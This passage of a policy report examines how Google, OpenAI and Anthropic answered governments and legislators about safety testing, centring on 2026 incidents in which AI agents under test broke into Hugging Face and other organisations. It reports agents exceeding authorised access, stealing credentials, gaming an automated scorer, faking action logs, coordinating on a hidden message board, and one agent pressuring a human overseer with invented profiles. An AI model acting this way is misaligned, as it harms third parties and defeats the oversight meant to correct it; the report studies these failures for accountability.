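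Both readings would make the promise almost worthless. If a company will not say whether any government has tested its most advanced model, even when a journalist asks, it has not explained how governments are involved. Google DeepMind therefore probably broke this commitment from early April until 29 August. It then named only some of the testers and did not say what they had found. Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner who signed the letter, had asked for basic facts such as the timeline and the identity of the testers.

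### Why the organisers chose Google

Some other companies had done no better. When the letter appeared, Elon Musk's xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool in February 2025, as long as Google took to publish its first card. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, according to Nolan. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Google could not have made that argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most advanced model.

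By the summer, Google's documents compared quite well with those of some rivals. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), reports eight pages on frontier risks in Google's 17-page card, though only half a page on outside evaluations. Another developer's 22-page technical report contained nothing on safety evaluations.

This complaint about fairness is reasonable, and it weakens the signatories' claim that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the standards, since OpenAI's delay over Deep Research came earlier. But it does not show that Google kept its Seoul commitments, because each company made them for itself.

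Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other apparent violations, and that it had picked Google because its AI laboratory was nearby, in London. The choice was practical, but a letter to the nearest company could not show which developer had the worst record. Miller thought the answer was "real regulation", because voluntary commitments were "just not working".

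The government showed little sign of providing it. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But in February 2025 the press reported that ministers had delayed their plans to regulate AI while they sought closer alignment with the Trump administration. Neither TIME nor Fortune reported a government response on the day of the letter, and PauseAI UK's page for the letter does not show one.

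### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. It again called the release a "preview", but this time it published the model card and safety results at the same time, as a writer for the newsletter thezvi noted. In the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google said it had given "early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It had withheld this kind of information about Gemini 2.5 Pro for five months.

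Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also says that outside evaluators chose their own methods and that their findings informed Google's judgement that the model had not reached any critical level. The evaluators tested a similar, earlier version of the model. This is close to what the clause on assessing risk describes, because the results arrived in time to affect the release.

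In the report, Google gave the testers' conclusions without naming who had reached them. For radiological and nuclear risks, for example, one or more unnamed evaluators rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Readers could learn from the launch post that AISI had early access, but they could not tell which findings, if any, were AISI's. Outside testers can more easily correct a company's summary of their work if the public knows the work is theirs.

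On 11 December 2025 Google DeepMind announced a new research agreement with AISI. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". AISI did test Gemini 2.5 Pro, but late. Under the agreement, the company will share models, data and ideas for joint research on subjects including how to monitor AI systems' reasoning. The company did not promise in the announcement to give AISI every major model before release, which would have closed the gap that the Gemini 2.5 Pro episode exposed.

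Google continued to publish model cards, including the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026. Some were less self-contained than others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, for example, refers readers to the card for the model's predecessor for more on its limitations. This is a reasonable way to avoid repetition if little has changed, but readers have to work out for themselves what has changed.

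Google changed the order of release with Gemini 4. On 30 September 2026 it unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of the model's safety, appeared on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, has sections on independent external testing for frontier risks in general and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in particular. Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and cyber defenders again got it first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

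There is a good safety argument for this order, because it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. But it also shows a flaw in the British signatories' proposed definition, which would count a model as deployed once it was "publicly accessible". A model that only selected partners can use would not count, so Google could give outside companies a powerful model weeks before it had to publish a safety report. A definition that covered any use outside the developer would have been harder to get around.

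## How fully OpenAI and Anthropic answered House members in 2026

The House members who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 had to ask for facts that only the companies held, whereas the British signatories could check most of their complaint against documents Google had published. Both companies replied, and OpenAI also published a technical report that covers much of what it left out of its reply. But according to Greg Casar, neither company told him how often its models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year.

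### The break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled, which linked the two incidents. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

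Anthropic's three incidents were smaller but took much longer to come to light. During hacking exercises run with the testing contractor Irregular, three Claude models got into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found the incidents itself, in a search of 141,006 test runs that it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Six runs were involved, four of them affecting the same organisation, according to the announcement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three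 incidents* reported that none had noticed and that Anthropic had not yet reached one of them. The two accounts are consistent if the third organisation was the one Anthropic had not reached.

### The letters of 10 August

Rep. Greg Casar and Rep. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letter to OpenAI, which has 29 signatories and 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The letter to Anthropic, also released by Casar's office, has 17 questions and 22 signatories, all of whom also signed the OpenAI letter. In both letters, the members asked the company to publish its logs and to answer by 24 August.

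They also cited newer incidents. On 4 August AISI had reported that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions involving real people or outside accounts during its tests. In the worst case, according to the members, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online profiles and used them to pressure the person overseeing a software project.

The members asked both companies whether anyone had warned of the risk, whether the company had told any government body, and how often in the past year an internally deployed model had gone beyond its authorised boundary. They also asked OpenAI about a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, and asked Anthropic why Irregular had not noticed the break-ins.

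Anthropic met the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late. The Next Web, citing Casar's office, dated OpenAI's reply 2 September, but Casar's own response, also dated 2 September, says the reply came on 31 August. In two letters that he alone signed, Casar called both companies' replies "insufficient". He acknowledged in a press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), that both had provided "some information".

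### OpenAI's reply and its reports

In its reply to Casar, OpenAI referred him to published material and made some commitments. Reuters saw the reply and described it in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its engineers were working on automated shutdown, that it would watch more closely which tools its systems used, and that it had made it harder for models under test to reach the internet.

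OpenAI had announced most of this in a blog post on 26 August. It wrote that it now monitored the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had also locked away the research model behind most of the attack, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

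Members therefore had to look for most of their answers in the published reports. The first rating in the table is Casar's verdict on the reply, taken from his follow-up letter to OpenAI (Casar, 2026), except for prior warnings, where it comes from the letter he and 19 colleagues sent in October. The last column is a separate rating that also counts OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood review, both published on 26 August.

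| Question to OpenAI | Casar's rating of the reply | What the two reports contain | Rating with the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. When did each stage happen? | No complaint | A dated list of events, starting on 20 April | Answered |
| 1h. What data did the models take or expose? | Not answered | The main kinds of data and credentials, but no full account of where they went | Partly answered |
| 4. How many times did models reach the internet without permission? | Not answered | Several dated cases from 26 May, but no total | Partly answered |
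| 6. Had anyone warned OpenAI of the risk? | Not answered | Signs that staff missed from late May, but no warnings | Not answered |
| 7. Will it guarantee no recurrence, and hold back from self-improving AI until it can? | Not answered | Many new safeguards, but neither commitment | Partly answered |
| 8d. Which earlier tests ran with monitoring disconnected? | Not answered | Nothing on the reported cases | Not answered |
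| 11. How had OpenAI classified the models under its Preparedness Framework? | Not answered | No classification | Not answered |
| 12d. What were the prompt, the scoring incentives and the models' reasoning? | Not answered | Descriptions, with short extracts of reasoning | Partly answered |
| 13. How often in the past year did an internally deployed model exceed its authority? | Not answered | No total | Not answered |
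| 21b. Did OpenAI inform law enforcement or any government agency? | Not answered | Contacts with affected companies, but no agency named | Not answered |
| Will OpenAI publish the logs? | Not released | Extracts only | Not answered |

Casar was right that OpenAI gave no totals, and the company was well placed to estimate them. For its technical report, it used AI to review the reasoning in millions of past runs, and it published charts showing the rate of out-of-bounds probing rise during one training run. Counting incidents is harder than charting a rate, because someone has to decide what counts as one incident. OpenAI could still have explained that difficulty and given a range.

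The missing Preparedness Framework rating is probably the most serious gap. Under the framework, a model's rating determines which safeguards it must have, so without the rating nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company followed its own rules. The members had reason to doubt that it did. They wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated high-risk for cybersecurity without the protections the framework prescribed against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI justified this by saying the model could not work alone for long periods, but admitted that it lacked robust tests of that ability. In question 22, the members asked how OpenAI would now comply. Casar did not repeat that question in September, although the July agents had worked without direction for days.

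Casar was too harsh on some other points, including the May and June activities that OpenAI mentioned only in a footnote to its reply. OpenAI had described several of them in the technical report, and Casar used the report's dates elsewhere in the same letter. He also wrote that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that the tests went on each time. That is correct for 27 June, when the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and an improvised message board and advised against stopping the run. After the July alert, OpenAI took the affected software offline, paused some tests and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. His underlying criticism stands, because the agents were inside Hugging Face four days later.

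On question 12, the members said they would accept either the models' raw reasoning or a detailed account of it. OpenAI and the outside reviewers gave a detailed account, so the answer was incomplete only on the prompt and scoring incentives. Nobody could honestly give the guarantee requested in question 7, but OpenAI could easily have answered the other half of that question, whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself.

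OpenAI's published answers to some other questions were damaging to it. The members had asked when it could have stopped the incident, and the account of 27 June is a frank answer. They had also asked whether its forthcoming models belonged to the same family as those involved. OpenAI disclosed in the technical report that one of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July was from the same family as Astra, its next release, though with different later training. Casar did not raise this in his follow-up.

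### How much METR and Redwood could see

Casar and Blumenthal gave different accounts of the period that the outside reviewers could study, and other published accounts also differ. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood's summary gave the same week.

Casar's longer period is the review's official scope. METR explained in a footnote that OpenAI had set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, but that virtually all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later, which accounts for the single week. They saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software that had hosted the message board and erased the messages. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, on 29 to 31 July, 5 to 6 August and 15 to 16 August.

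OpenAI had planned only one visit but invited the reviewers back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the third they received more, bringing the total to about 1,300, with the agents' reasoning unredacted. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model.

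METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. Casar's phrase "hand-picked investigators" leaves out how much more the investigators could see by the third visit, but METR's own account supports his concern about independence.

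He was also right that the analysis was weak. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and METR expected that some errors had gone unnoticed. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. METR saw no sign that the agents lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had.

The reviewers still established facts that the members needed. Casar used their estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and some 700 had joined the attack. He was less careful when he wrote that agents had faked records of their actions "to avoid detection", which a reader would take to mean detection by people. The reviewers concluded that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer that they believed would mark their test. OpenAI reported little evidence that the agents were trying to fool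 human reviewers.

METR's review was limited mainly by its scope. It did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. As a result, no outside party has checked OpenAI's most reassuring claim, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

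### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied on time, but Casar judged its reply more harshly, writing that it had failed to fully answer a majority of his questions. The ratings below come from Casar (2026), his follow-up to Anthropic. "Failed to fully answer" could mean a partial answer or none, so the table uses "not fully answered".

| Question to Anthropic | Casar's rating | What he found missing |
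|---|---|---|
| 4. Had anyone warned Anthropic of the risk? | Not answered | Any response to the question |
| 10. How often in the past year did an internally deployed model exceed its authority? | Not answered | A count, whom Anthropic told, and which internal systems a model could reach |
| 13b. Has Anthropic found every unauthorised action? | Not fully answered | Which models, tests and dates its search covered |
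| 14. What rules govern reporting an incident to leaders, victims and the government? | Not fully answered | The rules themselves |
| 16. Did Anthropic test its explanation by anything other than reading transcripts? | Complained of few results | The results of follow-up experiments |
| Will Anthropic publish the logs? | Not released | The logs |

Casar's "majority" is only just accurate. He listed points from eight of the 17 questions and complained separately about question 16, which makes nine. One of his complaints was slightly unfair, because the August letter asked whether Anthropic believed it had found every unauthorised action, and on what basis, but not which tests and dates the search of 141,006 runs covered.

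That question proved worthwhile, because Anthropic's search had missed the fourth break-in. A fuller description of the search might have helped others see what it had left out.

The members' most searching question was about Anthropic's explanation of its models' behaviour. The company had blamed the incidents on its test setup and operations, not on misaligned models, saying the models had believed that the internet access was simulated. Its evidence was the models' written reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, had found that such reasoning often leaves out what is driving a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the explanation in any other way, such as by examining the models' internal workings or rerunning the tests under changed conditions.

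Anthropic's reply described follow-up experiments but, according to Casar, gave little information about the results. He quoted Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5 had recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, and had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". He argued that the members had asked Anthropic to rule out exactly this possibility.

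CyberScoop reported that Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. If that account is right, a false belief that it was in a simulation cannot easily excuse the model. CyberScoop also reported that the unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This is better evidence for Anthropic, since it suggests that at least one model behaved differently when it thought the harm was real.

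Anthropic later published some of the results Casar wanted. In its assessment of the incidents, it tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still "at concerning rates", and in every case they first stated that the environment was simulated. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, but the models were correct that the environment was simulated, and the company warned against assuming that they would behave the same way in the real world.

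### The dispute over the logs

METR's footnotes come closest to giving either company's reason for withholding the logs. The reviewers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and removed some figures, so the reviewers paraphrased other passages. This supports the suspicion that OpenAI was protecting trade secrets as well as security, but it explains only the limits on quotation, not why OpenAI withheld everything else.

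In late July, OpenAI had promised only a technical report once its review was complete (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI could therefore say it had kept its promise, even though it had not provided what Casar requested.

The size of a complete release would also limit its usefulness to the public. The message board alone held more than 70,000 messages and files, and most of the 1,300 transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. METR's team could not have read them unaided in the time it had. Other researchers could divide the work and take longer, but few members of Congress would learn much directly from the files.

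The stronger argument for access is that the logs would let others test particular claims. Anthropic assured the members in its reply that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. Outsiders would also need logs to check OpenAI's statement of 29 October, reported by Constantin, that in a replay its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead. An independent tester would need only the runs behind each claim and could work under the same confidentiality terms as METR.

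### The 15 September deadline

Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer the August questions in full, and asked them to release their future findings. He also newly asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected and reviewed network records from the test environments, and whether it would pause comparable training or deployments until METR finished its review. He asked when Anthropic would issue a report as thorough as OpenAI's, with METR's findings in full.

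Neither company is known to have answered by the deadline or since, though either may have replied privately. By the deadline, OpenAI also had senators' questions about the same facts to answer. A private reply from OpenAI seems unlikely, because in their letter of 29 October Casar and his colleagues still criticised its 31 August reply for leaving out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. The members had asked about such warnings in August, in question 6, and Casar did not list that question in September among those OpenAI had left unanswered.

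## Which letters led to briefings, investigations or subpoenas

Casar wrote without a committee's backing, but OpenAI and Anthropic both sent him written replies. Few other legislators who wrote to the two companies between November 2025 and September 2026 are publicly known to have received a comparable response. The table lists seven more requests. Three came from committee or subcommittee chairs, and two of those led to a public hearing.

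| Sender | Request | Deadline | Latest public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reps. Garbarino, Ogles and Brecheen (chairs) | Testimony from Anthropic's chief executive | Confirm by 3 December 2025 | Another Anthropic official testified on 17 December |
| Reps. Ogles (chair) and Ramirez (ranking member), 31 July 2026 | A briefing from OpenAI | "As soon as possible" | None |
| Senator Hawley (subcommittee chair), 9 September 2026 | 16 answers and documents from OpenAI | 1 October 2026 | Hearing on 30 September without OpenAI; no answers published |
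| Rep. Gottheimer, 2 April 2026 | Answers from Anthropic on leaks and safety policies | None reported | None |
| Rep. Casar and 18 others, 10 August 2026 | Hearings with AI chief executives, arranged by the Speaker | "Immediately" | None |
| Senator Blumenthal, 9 September 2026 | Seven answers from OpenAI | 24 September 2026 | None |
| Senator Van Hollen, 10 September 2026 | Access to OpenAI's information for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediate | Press statement |

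Some of these people may have learned more in private.

### Anthropic's testimony in December 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. On 26 November Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and two of its subcommittee chairs wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify three weeks later (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025).

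Amodei did not appear, and Anthropic's witness was Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, according to the official transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The chairs may not have minded. They had addressed the letter to Amodei personally, but they asked only for "representatives from each company" in a press release the same day, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Graham probably also knew more about the attack than Amodei.

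Graham testified under oath, but much of his account was already public. The chairs had quoted Anthropic's report in their invitation, including its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and its admission that the model sometimes made up passwords it claimed to have stolen. Graham added that the hackers had used Claude to do the work of a 10-person team under one human operator, and that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

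James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, later sent Graham a written question about keeping AI models safe as quantum computing develops. The answer, printed with the transcript, consists of Anthropic's recommendations that Congress make the government's model-testing centre permanent, set up formal channels for sharing intelligence on threats, and keep advanced chips from authoritarian countries.

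The hearing was easy for Anthropic because the wrongdoers were Chinese hackers and the company had caught them. Andy Ogles, who chaired it, closed by thanking the witnesses, suggesting an outside working group that would report to Congress, and promising to be available by phone at any hour. The case shows that an AI company will send a senior official when a committee asks about someone else's misconduct, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to questions about its own.

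### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

In his investigation of OpenAI, Josh Hawley wanted the company's internal communications, detailed technical information and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). He also complained that METR and Redwood had been given "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath".

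Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline, so senators could not count on having OpenAI's answers by then. He said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, and that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

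Five days is short notice for a chief executive, and the House committee had given Amodei three weeks. Altman sometimes testifies, as he did to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. OpenAI could have offered a deputy, as Anthropic had done, but neither side has mentioned such an offer.

Without OpenAI, the senators' best source on the break-in was Chris Painter, the president of METR. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Those that joined the message board and attacked Hugging Face were therefore a minority. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

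Painter could speak only from what OpenAI had shown METR, mostly one week of transcripts. He could not tell the senators why executives let the tests continue or what staff had told them beforehand. Hawley had asked about such decisions, which only people at OpenAI could have explained.

The other witnesses spoke more about AI in general than about OpenAI. They included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused its non-disparagement terms. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a form they did not fully understand. This helps explain why Blumenthal and others worried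 that the next incident would be hard to investigate.

OpenAI has not published any answers to Hawley's 16 questions. If Hawley wanted a subpoena to get them, his ranking member, Andy Kim, might well agree. Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the hearing that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments. Some of Hawley's fellow Republicans would probably be less enthusiastic. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both used the hearing to stress the need to stay ahead of China.

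### Briefings behind closed doors

No account of the briefing that Ogles and Delia Ramirez requested has become public. They announced their letter on 3 August and wanted the briefing "as soon as possible", according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Besides the break-in, they raised the problem that safety restrictions on AI models can stop a company's defenders from using those models to investigate an attack.

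OpenAI had little reason to refuse, because it was already briefing the committee's staff. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the staff the week before on what their newest models could mean for critical infrastructure security. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement". OpenAI said it had held several briefings that week with House and Senate committees and one with the White House, and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly. Garbarino was also hosting private round tables with AI executives.

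Seniority can get a legislator a private meeting without the power to compel one. Days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, Altman was due to visit Mark Warner, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. Warner's spokesperson would not say what the two planned to discuss.

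Private briefings may be more useful to legislators than written replies, since legislators can ask follow-up questions and companies can discuss security flaws they would not want to publish. But these briefings do not inform the public, and they leave other members of Congress with no record to check later statements against.

### Members without a committee

Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic on 2 April 2026. He opened by backing the company in its dispute with the Pentagon, Axios reported, and then asked why it had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols. He also asked about Claude's capabilities and the risk that outsiders would misuse it, and was worried that hackers would exploit Anthropic's forthcoming model, Mythos. Two days earlier, Anthropic had told reporters that human error had caused a leak of part of its coding tool's source code and that no customer data was exposed.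 That statement did not address the safety protocols, and no reply to Gottheimer is public.

Anthropic did not discover its model's January break-in until August, so neither a full reply nor its April briefing to the House committee could have included the most important fact. Legislators' questions can reveal only what a company already knows, unless they prompt it to investigate.

Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every time its agents had escaped containment, because a member of its staff had told TIME that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice its agents leaving nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website over several weeks. The researchers who found the messages suspected that OpenAI knew about the site by June.

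The last question in the letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office was about the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which Jason Kwon had cited in 2024 when senators asked about independent oversight. Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the break-ins and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. The answers would show whether the committee has any influence. OpenAI could give most of them without revealing anything useful to hackers, but it has not done so publicly. METR had already partly answered another question, about limits on the outside review, by explaining the scope that OpenAI had set.

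According to ABC News, OpenAI responded to both Chris Van Hollen and Hawley with one statement to the press that pointed to its published report. The statement did not address Van Hollen's request that federal cybersecurity agencies be able to assess the models for themselves.

Casar's request to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, for hearings with AI chief executives has also had no known result. In the letter, published by his office, Casar and 18 other Democrats also asked for independent experts to testify. Johnson and President Trump met AI executives on 29 September, but in private. The White House announced afterwards that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values, including "layers of controls and audits", and Trump called it "morally binding". No one can enforce it, as with the White House commitments the companies made three years earlier.

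The experts got their public hearing the next day before a subcommittee chaired by Hawley, who agreed with Casar on little else.

### Alabama's subpoena

State attorneys general can act without a majority in Congress. They enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and many can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. In early August 2026, Alabama joined a 15-state letter demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of tests that had led to the break-in until it could show it could run them safely.

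On 24 August, the day OpenAI's reply to Casar was due, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it was investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, and wanted all potentially relevant documents, data and information.

Just over three weeks later, on 16 September, Marshall's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said in a television interview that the state had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Robertson was the Republican candidate to succeed Marshall, so she had a political reason to sound tough on a technology company, but her complaint was fairly mild. She did not accuse OpenAI of refusing, and companies commonly negotiate over a demand this broad and hand over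 documents in batches.

She said Alabama wanted to know what had gone wrong and how OpenAI would fix it before deciding on further action. Members of Congress had been asking for much the same information. She also argued that attorneys general had tools "a lot more agile" than lawmaking in Congress. Alabama did move quickly, going from a joint letter to a subpoena within a month.

The legal basis is less certain. Consumer law mostly deals with companies that mislead or mistreat their customers, and the main victim here was another company. Alabama might have to show that OpenAI misled people about how safe its systems were, which is different from showing that it ran a careless test. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that laws against unfair and deceptive practices could be used against AI companies, as could negligence and product liability claims.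 But he preferred a new statute, because he thought applying the old laws would produce years of confusing case law.

A private lawsuit may also force OpenAI to hand over evidence it has not given to Congress, if a judge lets the case proceed. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued the company in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Liu.

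### Laws that require a report

An attorney general or legislator has to know about an incident before asking about it. At the September hearing, Kim worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents there had been, because companies might never report many of them. Incident-reporting laws are meant to solve this problem by requiring developers to report incidents before officials ask.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027,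 sets a 72-hour limit.

The Californian definition is narrow. It covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
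- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody died or was injured in the break-ins, so only the last category could plausibly apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company, and that they caused nothing close to a catastrophe. But the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and Painter testified that the agents had tried to interfere with logs. Anthropic could more easily defend not reporting, since its models seem to have attacked real companies without trying to deceive anyone at Anthropic. Both companies could reasonably have concluded that they had nothing to report.

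The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a developer should send a first report within five days if its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A break-in at 41 Hugging Face servers looks much more like a reportable incident under the EU's rules than under California's.

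OpenAI's argument that the model mainly responsible was never on the market does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also attacked Hugging Face, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe by July. The duty was in force by then, but the Commission could not penalise violations until 2 August. SB 53 addresses unreleased models more directly, because it also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

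The public learns little under either law. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The AI Office publishes nothing about the reports it receives. For now, the public depends on questions such as Casar's to find out whether a company used these channels, and OpenAI did not answer his.

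### What legal force has added so far

The public has so far learned almost nothing from legally binding demands. Alabama has not published any documents from OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic only in October. By contrast, OpenAI published its technical report and replied to Casar within six weeks of disclosing its role in the break-in.

This comparison overstates the effect of letters, because OpenAI had promised the technical report before any of these legislators wrote to it about the break-in. It also understates the effect of subpoenas, because investigators usually keep what they collect confidential until they sue or settle, and a few weeks or months is a short time to comply with a large demand.

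After an incomplete answer to his letter, Casar could only write again. Alabama issued a subpoena, so if it decides that OpenAI is holding documents back, it can ask a court to order their release. It has not yet said that it will. If it does, the case would be the first real test of whether a subpoena gets more information about the break-in than OpenAI is willing to volunteer.

### The bills

Several of the letter writers have also proposed laws, but in most cases the letters did not lead to the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, about ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which range from loss of control over a system to serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. Blumenthal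 promoted the bill in his letter to OpenAI, and again around the time of Hawley's hearing.

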